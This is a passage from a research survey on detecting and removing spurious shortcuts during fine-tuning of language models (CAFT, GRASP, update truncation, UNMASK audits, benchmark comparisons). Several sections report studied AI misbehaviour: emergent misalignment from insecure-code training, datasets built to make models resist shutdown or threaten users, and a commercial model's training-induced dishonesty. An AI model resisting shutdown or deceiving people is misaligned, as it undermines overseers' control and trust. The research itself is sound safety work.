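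Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain emergent misalignment as a shortcut. Every training example fits both "write insecure code" and "act like someone with bad intentions", and the loss does not distinguish between them. They cite a control experiment by Betley and others in which the same code with an educational framing caused no emergent misalignment. The problem has the same structure as a shortcut based on a surface feature like "never", though here the shortcut is a persona.

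Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and others proposed in 2025, blocks such a shortcut during training. The researchers first look for directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept, using either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, or a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, they remove each chosen direction d, a vector of length one, from the activations h at every step:

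$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

The method removes the direction during fine-tuning but not when the finished model is used. Because strengthening the direction cannot lower the training loss, the model has to learn the task in another way.

Drake and Eberstadt applied the same idea to a single direction, the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. After LoRA training on insecure code, 2.0% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned when they blocked this direction, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction of the same size. Adding a statement to the training prompts that the insecure code was a legitimate security exercise worked better, reducing misalignment from 4.75% to zero of 800 answers without a search for a direction.

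### GRASP: blocking the largest direction of the update

CAFT requires someone to recognise the unwanted concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues avoid this step by looking at the update ΔW, the difference between a weight matrix after and before fine-tuning. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

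Each part responds to one input pattern v and writes one output pattern u, and its singular value σ gives its strength. Their method, GRASP, uses the strongest part:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix that LoRA changed, compute the update and record u₁ and v₁. Discard everything else from this run.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on the same data. At every step, remove the recorded part from the gradient G before updating the weights:

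$$G \leftarrow G - (u_1^{\top} G\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

If u₁ and v₁ each pointed along the first coordinate, this would set one entry of the gradient matrix to zero and leave the others unchanged. Unlike CAFT, GRASP keeps whatever the pretrained model's activations already represent in that direction and only prevents fine-tuning from adding to it.

Nothing in these steps tells the shortcut apart from the task. That depends on three assumptions:

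- The shortcut pushes the weights the same way in every example, and only the strength of the push varies.
- The task is varied, so its pushes spread over many directions. Insecure code, for example, includes several unrelated kinds of flaw.
- The shortcut surprises the pretrained model much more than the task does, so its total push is much stronger.

Let a be the average strength of the shortcut's push, t that of the task, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the recorded part matches the true shortcut direction with a score of at least

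$$1 - \frac{2t}{a\sqrt{r}}$$

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If the shortcut is four times as strong as the task and the task spreads over 25 directions, the score is at least 0.9. If they are equally strong and the task has only four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after training on insecure code. The task score is the share of completions with a security flaw, the behavior the data were meant to teach. The model scored 39.9% before fine-tuning.

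| Training | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA without correction | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
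| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The fall from 59.1% to zero overstates the effect on misalignment, because the larger figure includes incoherent answers. Without them, the fall is from 4.0% to zero. GRASP reached its task score of 92.3% after three passes over the data, while the uncorrected model was trained for about two. After two passes, GRASP scored 86.2%, in the same range as CAFT. GRASP's clearest advantage is that misalignment stayed at zero as training continued, whereas it returned with a labelled direction.

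In a second experiment, on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2.7% to 0.5% without changing the task score. Removing the same direction only at inference reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but it halved the task score and caused 65 refusals in 800 answers.

The third experiment used 3,407 real Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them with a right-wing slant. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The model's financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 for substance with GRASP, better than the 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model had scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so a developer would have done better not to train on these posts.

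GRASP removes the largest direction regardless of what it represents. In MultiNLI, where negation words are rare, the largest direction probably represents the task, so removing it could do harm. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the direction first, which requires some of the human judgment the method was meant to avoid.

Blocking a direction can also increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from the misaligned direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Pushing away from random directions did not raise it. They suggest that the model was learning the persona as part of its solution, so the optimiser compensated by moving further towards it. They did not test GRASP, which acts on gradients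 rather than activations.

### Cutting off the tail of the update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, also decompose the update, but they keep its largest parts and discard the rest:

$$\tilde{W} = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

They applied this to every weight matrix after full fine-tuning, with no further training. They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP, a dataset of question pairs. They measured the accuracy gap between examples where the cue is right and examples where it is wrong. For each model and dataset, they chose the share of parts that reduced this gap most while lowering accuracy by less than two points.

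The gap shrank in all twelve cases, by 23% (Gemma 3 1B on MultiNLI) to 68% (Qwen2.5 0.5B on CivilComments). The best results came from keeping only 5% to 20% of the parts. The discarded parts are not negligible, since 90% of the update's total squared size is spread over 73% to 78% of the parts.

Three controls support the claim that the order of the parts matters. Keeping the smallest parts instead of the largest destroyed accuracy faster than it closed the gap. Keeping a random selection gave results in between. Training with LoRA on CivilComments, at ranks from 16 to 256, never matched both the accuracy of full fine-tuning and the small gap achieved by truncation, so a low rank is not enough by itself.

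Truncating a model requires no group labels, but using the size of the gap to choose how much to truncate does, as with Just Train Twice. Sun and Troitskii report the best reduction on the same validation data they used for that choice, so their figures are probably somewhat too favourable. It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to the shortcut, because truncation moves a model back towards its pretrained state and would shrink the gap anyway if the pretrained model had a smaller one. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that each result may mix the two effects.

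They built one case where truncation should fail. In the training data, a marker preceded every negative film review and no positive ones, and the pretrained model could already classify reviews well. After full fine-tuning, the model followed the marker and was only 51% accurate on balanced test data. As they removed more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank. With 5% of the parts left, the model was 87% accurate, close to its 88% before fine-tuning. Truncation had undone the training without separating the shortcut from the task.

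### Is the shortcut in the largest part or the smallest?

GRASP finds the shortcut in the largest part of the update, while Sun and Troitskii find it among the smallest parts. The two results come from different training methods and different kinds of shortcut, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

The training method changes the shape of the update. In two of the GRASP experiments, the largest part of the LoRA update held 60% and 63% of the variance, far more than in any of Sun and Troitskii's full updates. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites earlier findings that full updates need 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to hold 90% of their squared size, and that LoRA adds new dominant directions while full fine-tuning does not.

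The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can also affect whether a model learns the shortcut. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with both methods. LoRA at rank 32 led to 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning to 0.3%. The LoRA update was 3.7 times as concentrated on the misaligned direction as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for the full update. Within LoRA, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. They suggest that a small update has too little room for a separate solution to the coding task, so the model uses the existing persona instead. Because full fine-tuning hardly produced this shortcut, the comparison can't show where in a full update the shortcut would have been.

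Two other results suggest that the kind of shortcut matters even when the method is the same. In the first, Sun and Troitskii also used full fine-tuning, but the shortcut was a planted marker. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they closed only about 24% of the marker's gap by keeping 20% of the update's parts. A strong, consistent cue therefore seems to occupy the large parts of a full update as well.

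The second is Drake and Eberstadt's truncation of a model that had become misaligned through full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misalignment returned gradually as they kept more parts, and had almost fully returned when they kept the largest 256. In matrices with 5,120 singular values, that is 5%, the smallest share that Sun and Troitskii kept, so Sun and Troitskii's truncation would have left most of this misalignment in place. Removing only the largest part, as GRASP does, would probably have missed most of it too. This evidence comes from a single training run.

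One explanation that fits all of these results is that fine-tuning puts whatever pushes the weights most strongly and consistently into the largest parts of the weight update. For insecure code under LoRA, that is the persona, which every example shares. In CivilComments it is the task, because only a minority of comments mention the identities that act as the cue. LoRA would strengthen this effect by restricting the update to a few directions. If this is right, GRASP suits data in which an unwanted trait appears in nearly every example, and truncation suits weaker cues such as those in NLI. Neither group has tested its method on the other's data.

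Researchers could decide between the explanations by training the same pretrained model separately with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on two datasets, insecure code and MultiNLI with a planted cue. They would vary the cue's agreement with the label from 60% to 100%. They would then divide each update into bands of equal squared size, remove one band at a time, and measure how much task accuracy falls and how much the shortcut changes. The bands must be equal because the largest part makes up most of a LoRA update but very little of a full one. If the training method explains the disagreement, the shortcut should be in the top band under LoRA and in the bottom band under full fine-tuning, for both datasets. If the kind of shortcut explains it, the planted cue should move from the bottom band to the top as its agreement with the label rises, under both training methods.

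## 2022 to 2026: automated audits of data before training

The methods in the previous section change a model during or after fine-tuning. A developer who found the cues beforehand could fix the data and avoid an expensive second training run. Partial-input baselines and word statistics help find cues, but someone has to decide which part of the input to hide or which features to count. Researchers have since tried to automate that choice and, more recently, to predict effects of training data that no list of cues would describe.

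### Comparing two datasets

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, looked for words that matter to a model on one dataset but not on another dataset for the same task. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a fine-tuned BERT classifier and record how much attention it pays to each word when it builds the representation from which it predicts the label. Average this over the dataset, and lower the scores of rare words.
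2. Score the words in a second dataset with the same model, and rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. Rank the words by how much higher they score on the first dataset.
4. Replace each high-ranking word with synonyms, and keep it as a suspected shortcut if the model's accuracy changes markedly.

"Great" matters in both film and restaurant reviews, while "Spielberg" may matter only in film reviews. "Delicious" also matters in only one of the two datasets, but it is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive, so step 4 is needed to distinguish such words from shortcuts. Replacing "delicious" with a synonym should leave the prediction unchanged. But when the researchers changed "bread" to "loaf" in a complaint about a kitchen product, the model's prediction switched from negative to positive.

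The comparison fails if both datasets contain the cue. *UNMASK*, a study from August 2026, argues that datasets often share cues because they share an annotation procedure. SNLI and MultiNLI, for example, share negation cues, so the method would treat those cues as legitimate evidence. The method also examines mostly single words, so it misses cues such as word overlap, and it requires an already fine-tuned model.

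### Cues as executable rules

*UNMASK* doesn't need the second dataset because it has a language model propose the cues. Each proposal includes a short Python expression that is either true or false for any example. The rule for negation is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words such as "never", "not" and "didn't". A program can run such a rule on a whole dataset, and anyone can read it and find its mistakes. The negation rule is case-sensitive, so it misses the "No" in a hypothesis that begins with "No one".

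The first four steps require only labelled data and can run before fine-tuning:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch.
2. A program removes patterns with nearly identical descriptions. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. The program then merges similar rules that are true for mostly the same examples.
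3. The program sets aside 30% of the examples and tests on the other 70% whether each rule goes with a label more often than chance would explain.
4. It repeats the test on the 30% it set aside, discards rules that fail, and keeps the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.

The other three need the fine-tuned model:

5. Among examples where the rule is true but points to the wrong label, check whether the model predicts that wrong label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
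6. Have GPT-4o edit examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label the same. The rule itself confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without being told the original label.
7. Measure how far the model's probability for the cue's label falls after the edit. The cue counts as a shortcut if the average fall exceeds three percentage points and is statistically significant.

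On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, which step 2 reduced to 172 distinct working rules. A complete run, including the edits, cost less than $10 in language model fees.

### Working out an odds ratio

Steps 3 and 4 measure the strength of a cue by its odds ratio. The odds of a label are the number of examples that have it divided by the number that don't. The odds ratio is the label's odds among examples with the cue divided by its odds among examples without the cue.

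The table shows this for the negation rule on the 1,500 MultiNLI examples set aside in step 3, a third of which are contradictions. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 158 | 140 |
| No negation word | 342 | 860 |

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{158 / 140}{342 / 860} = \frac{1.13}{0.40} \approx 2.8$$

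The exact odds ratio in the study is 2.86. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cue carries no information about the label. Because the ratio compares odds rather than shares, it is larger than the increase in the share of contradictions, which slightly less than doubles with a negation word, from 28% to 53%.

The odds ratio doesn't depend on how common the cue is, so a very rare cue can have a very high one. The highest among the ten selected MultiNLI rules, 10.01, is for a rule that is true when the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". By the same arithmetic, the rule was true for only about six of the 1,500 examples, five of them contradictions. If it had also been true for one more example that wasn't a contradiction, the odds ratio would have been about 5.

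Testing 172 rules against three labels means 516 tests. *UNMASK* uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead of the Bonferroni correction. The procedure is designed to keep false alarms below 5% of the accepted results on average. With 516 tests, Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.0001, while Benjamini-Hochberg accepted values up to 0.004. The looser standard is reasonable because a false alarm still has to pass the second test in step 4.

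### The MultiNLI cues

The table lists the ten rules that remained after step 4 on MultiNLI. The researchers tested each rule on BERT and RoBERTa, with three training runs of each model.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed as a shortcut in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | Both |
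| They share over half as many words as the shorter one has | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | 13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all their distinct words are shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | 11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | 8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | Both |
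| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | 6.7 | BERT |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | Neither |

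The test confirmed nine of the ten cues in BERT and six in RoBERTa. The odds ratio was a poor predictor of which cues mattered. Removing overlap had the largest effect on BERT, although overlap's odds ratios were among the lowest. The cue with the highest odds ratio was the only one the test confirmed in neither model.

That last result is weak evidence that the models ignore the cue. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the cues that passed. The cue failed because only 27 edited pairs were available, which gave the test about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence is stronger that RoBERTa relies little on the three cues confirmed only in BERT, because removing them lowered its probability by less than three points in every run. This fits the earlier finding that better pretrained models rely less on some cues.

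The audit found word overlap and negation without being given either cue, which the researchers count as a success. But GPT-4o's training data very likely included papers about both cues, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work on a dataset nobody has studied. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, also proposed nine of the ten cues, but the same objection applies.

### What the edits change

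The test in step 7 depends on edits that remove the cue and leave the label correct. A person checked 100 accepted edits from MultiNLI and CivilComments. The label was still correct in 94 of them, and the cue was gone in 98. The wrong labels are therefore too few to explain most of the effects.

Removing a cue without changing anything else is harder. The first rule in the table is true for about three quarters of all MultiNLI pairs. To make it false, an editor must leave the two sentences sharing at most two words, counting words like "the". This often requires rewriting most of a sentence. BERT's confidence may then drop because the new wording is less familiar or makes the inference harder, so the 15-point fall can't be attributed entirely to overlap.

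Other edits change too little. One hypothesis was that no temples in Nepal take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The edit removed every word on the rule's list, but the sentence is as negative as before. If BERT responds to negation in general, such edits would make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

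When an example contained several cues, GPT-4o also removed several at once. The temple edit removed four, and the same change in probability counted towards each. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are therefore upper bounds on the effect of any single cue.

### Sentiment words and identity terms

*UNMASK* tested whether a model depends on words such as "amazing" in film reviews, regardless of whether they count as spurious cues. On each of two datasets, IMDB and SST-2, the audit selected ten rules about words like "excellent" and "worst", with average odds ratios of about 5. Eight of the IMDB rules and five of the SST-2 rules occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none turned out to be a shortcut. Removing the words while keeping the review's verdict changed the model's predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average.

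The researchers expected this because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. The IMDB result has a simpler explanation: reviews average 231 tokens and usually give their verdict many times, so removing a few words leaves plenty of evidence. The SST-2 result is more informative because its sentences average 19 tokens, but it covers five rules and one training run. The test also kept the original verdict, so it cannot show whether "excellent" would mislead BERT in a sarcastic review.

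The results on CivilComments show that the test doesn't separate legitimate evidence from spurious cues. Six of the ten rules mention identities, and together they cover six of the benchmark's eight identities, all except "male" and "female". A ranking of single words by pointwise mutual information found only insults and none of the identities. All ten rules passed the test in both BERT and RoBERTa, but the largest effect came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". When GPT-4o removed these words but kept the comments toxic, BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 67 points. Most people would call an insult good evidence of toxicity, but the finding is still useful because it means BERT often misses toxic comments that are worded politely.

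### Cues in a benchmark for reward models

The researchers also ran the first four steps separately on each of the six parts of RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Movva and colleagues used to check their corrected reward model. The table gives one cue from each part that had any.

| Part of the benchmark | Cue | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | Response longer than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
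| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Maths | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Preferred | 2.83 |
| Ties (several correct answers) | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

In the remaining part, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed. The part may have no surface cues, or GPT-4o may not have proposed the right ones.

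A reward model could score well on some of these questions for the wrong reason. In the factuality part, responses with headings are preferred 47% of the time, and the odds ratio implies a rate of about 24% for responses without them. The safety cue is less worrying because the right answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, and refusals tend to contain an apology. The researchers did not test whether any reward model relies on these features, so the features are label cues but have not been shown to be shortcuts. They are still a reason to interpret small gains on the benchmark cautiously.

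### Side effects that no rule describes

A rule-based audit can find only patterns that can be written as code, so it misses cues such as topic, tone or persona. Emergent misalignment after training on insecure code is one example of what such an audit misses. In another, training on outdated bird names made a model act as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like these, too few to test a theory of why they occur. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a system to search for more. They wanted datasets that meet three conditions:

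- Fine-tuning on the data makes a model show a certain behaviour more often than before.
- The data look like ordinary training data.
- Someone who reads the data would not expect the behaviour.

They chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. Each dataset has about 150 prompts with responses. In one search method, a language model writes datasets from short descriptions, and the system fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on each dataset. The system keeps the descriptions whose datasets best meet the three conditions, has a language model revise them, and repeats the process. Another method trains a language model to rewrite ordinary examples so that each one pushes the small model towards the target behaviour.

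A search like this can exploit quirks of the model that judges the results. Ye and colleagues therefore rescored the fine-tuned models' answers with a stronger judge that the search had never used. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the target behaviour. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

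Most of the effects seen in the small model also appeared in others. When the researchers fine-tuned five more models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. Three language models had also been asked to predict each dataset's effect from a list of options. The share was 84% for datasets that all three predicted correctly and 53% for those that all three got wrong. Effects that were harder to predict were therefore more likely to depend on the model.

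### Can anyone predict the side effect?

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They excluded four people who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions on 64 datasets. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so a prediction counted as correct if it named any of them.

| | Any behaviour the dataset causes | Only the target behaviour |
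|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The 86% score for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, overstates how well it understood the data. When it didn't choose the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets cause. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, higher than the researchers' score. Ye and colleagues think this effect is so common because many kinds of fine-tuning make the small model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a standard refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol still did far better than the researchers on the stricter measure, which is more informative.

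The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and a professional audit would presumably take longer. They also chose from a list of only eight options, which a developer with a new dataset would not have. When language models had to name four possible side effects without a list, none of their guesses matched the target for 19% of the whole collection.

The collection also differs from the data companies use. It is all synthetic, the datasets are small, and the effects are often modest. Some effects did not recur when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same data again.

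### Predicting effects from a model's activations

Instead of reading the data, a developer can look at how a model represents them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a method that approximates the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights:

1. Run each training example through the model and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
2. Average these over all examples, which gives one vector h per layer.
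3. Ask the model test questions, and add a multiple of h to its activations a in each layer while it answers:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h$$

4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour in question.

The average should preserve anything the examples share that pushes the model towards a behaviour, while the differences between examples partly cancel out. The setting α controls the strength of the push. If α is too high, the model produces nonsense.

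The researchers tested this on datasets that make a model favour a certain animal, place or politician without mentioning it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
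| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction but the wrong size, and the one for New York City has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the preference for New York City, to 0.8%, so the hidden bias did not cause most of that fall. The method seems to miss changes caused by fine-tuning itself rather than by the content of the data.

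Even the good predictions depended partly on selection, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who has not yet fine-tuned the model has no result to compare the predictions with, and so cannot know which value to trust.

The method was less informative about safety. The researchers measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to attack prompts, which was 40.75% before fine-tuning.

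| Training data | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Harmless instructions, some on safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted an increase for all four datasets, but it ranked them incorrectly, so a developer could not use it to identify the most dangerous one. The two sets of instructions had the highest predictions but caused the smallest increases.

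Its main advantage is speed. A prediction took 10% to 27% of the computing time of fine-tuning in the four cases the researchers timed, so a developer could use it to decide which datasets to examine more closely. However, it gives a single answer for the whole dataset and doesn't identify the examples responsible. The researchers also expect prediction to be harder when biased examples are mixed with ordinary ones, as they would be in practice.

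### Training that Anthropic removed from Claude

Side effects also occur in commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting manipulation by other AI agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. According to Ye and colleagues, the side effect was discovered only after Opus 4.7 had been released.

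The difference appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a retail business. Opus 4.8 did not repeat the misaligned behaviour of Opus 4.7, but it made less money because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

Anthropic does not describe how it traced the dishonesty to this training or publish a comparison in which nothing else changed. Anthropic says in its release announcement that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, but the two versions differ in other ways too, so there is no way to tell how much of that improvement came from the removal.

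If the company's account is right, the same training taught both the useful skills and the dishonesty, and removing it removed both. The training plausibly taught both because a model can do well in a negotiation either by bargaining skilfully or by deceiving the other side, and training that rewards only the outcome does not distinguish between them. Anthropic says it is now working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model honest.

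## 2023 to 2026: corrections compared on text and images

Many methods can correct a shortcut, but most researchers have compared their own with only a few others. Since 2023, several groups have run broader comparisons. Most of their datasets contain images, so it isn't obvious which results hold for text.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. Three contain text: MultiNLI, CivilComments and MIMICNotes, a set of clinical notes for predicting whether a patient dies. The other nine contain photographs or chest X-rays. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best one three times.

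They distinguish four ways in which training data can differ from test data:

- **Spurious correlation:** a cue goes with a label in the training data but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some kinds of example, such as comments about one religion, are rare in training whatever their label.
- **Class imbalance:** one label is much rarer than another.
- **Attribute generalisation:** the test data contain kinds of example that never appear in training.

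The methods improved worst-group accuracy fairly consistently for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and not at all with attribute generalisation. Balancing the data only for the final classifier gained 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance, but nothing for the other two. Balancing the data for the layers below gained 1.1 points for attribute imbalance and nothing for the other three.

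The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods when developers have no group labels, even for choosing settings. The last row covers all the methods tested.

| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments | MIMICNotes | Waterbirds (images) | CelebA (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 66.4% | 63.2% | 80.4% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | 64.1% | 61.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 68.3% |
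| Just Train Twice | 65.1% | 51.0% | 83.8% | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| Class resampling | 66.8% | 61.0% | 82.6% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.8% | 64.4% | 80.2% | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| Largest gain of any method (points) | 0.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

The gains on the two best-known image datasets are far larger than those on text. But across all nine image datasets, the largest gain per dataset ranges from 0.1 points on one set of chest X-rays to 34.1 on another, so the type of data doesn't fully explain the difference.

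The missing group labels explain much of the poor result on MultiNLI. Without them, methods such as group DRO treat each class as a group, and the three MultiNLI classes are already equally common. With group labels, Sagawa and colleagues had gained almost 12 points on the same dataset.

Yang and colleagues also found that tracking accuracy on the worst label, instead of average accuracy, is a useful way to choose settings without group labels. On CivilComments, stopping training at the best worst-label accuracy left worst-group accuracy 3.2 points below what the ideal stopping point would have given, compared with 13.7 points for stopping at the best average accuracy. However, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of some label were wrong. A toxicity filter tuned for its worst group could therefore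 flag more harmless comments.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Averaging scores across datasets gives a clear winner only if methods rank similarly on each dataset. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) analysed the scores from the same project and found that the rankings often differed. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs with 60 labels.

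That example depends on whether group labels are available. Without them, last-layer retraining has the highest score on both datasets, although the NICO++ scores vary by three or four points between runs. A developer therefore needs a benchmark that matches their problem in both its data and the availability of group labels.

Bell and colleagues suggest that benchmarks disagree because they differ in how much harder the cue makes the task. They measure this by comparing two models on the worst group, one trained on the average loss (ERM) and one trained with small groups given more weight (RW):

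$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

K is positive if reweighting makes the correct labels in that group more probable. It is 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI, so reweighting helps on the first dataset and slightly hurts on the second.

The statistical link between cue and label does not predict this. Normalised mutual information, one measure of that link, is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The group counts in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) give about 0.04 for negation in MultiNLI and 0.02 for identity mentions in CivilComments. The weaker cue has the higher K, probably because K also depends on how easily a model can learn the cue and the task.

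Bell and colleagues conclude from their tests that MultiNLI is not a valid benchmark for spurious correlations, because its agreement with other benchmarks does not depend on how similar their K values are. This conclusion is weak because, as they note, K values from BERT and from an image network are not comparable, and CivilComments is the only other BERT benchmark in their study. MultiNLI can still separate methods, since group DRO reached 75.6% on it.

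They advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight datasets, this gave a better result than picking the method with the best average. All eight contain images, so nobody has shown that the advice works for text.

### Masking, swapping and mixing

Some corrections for images rely on edits that are hard to make in text. A developer can mask or replace the background of a photograph without changing the object in front. When Bell and colleagues replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with solid grey, K fell. They also built Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds that uses urban and rural scenes instead of land and water, and it had the same K as the original.

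A few text cues are just as easy to separate from the content. A program can delete an inserted date or replace a user's opinion without changing the meaning of the rest of the text. But deleting "not" usually changes what a sentence claims. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so there is no region to mask, and deleting the shared words would remove most of the content.

A language model can rewrite the whole sentence instead, but this is less certain to preserve the label than masking an image's background. In the hand check for *UNMASK*, GPT-4o's edits clearly preserved the label in 49 of 50 examples from CivilComments and 45 of 50 from MultiNLI. The other five MultiNLI examples were borderline cases where the edit softened the text, for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

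Mixup, another image method, also needs a different form for text. It averages two random training examples and their labels, and with photographs this can be done pixel by pixel. Words can't be averaged directly, so researchers have averaged the numerical representations of words or sentences instead.

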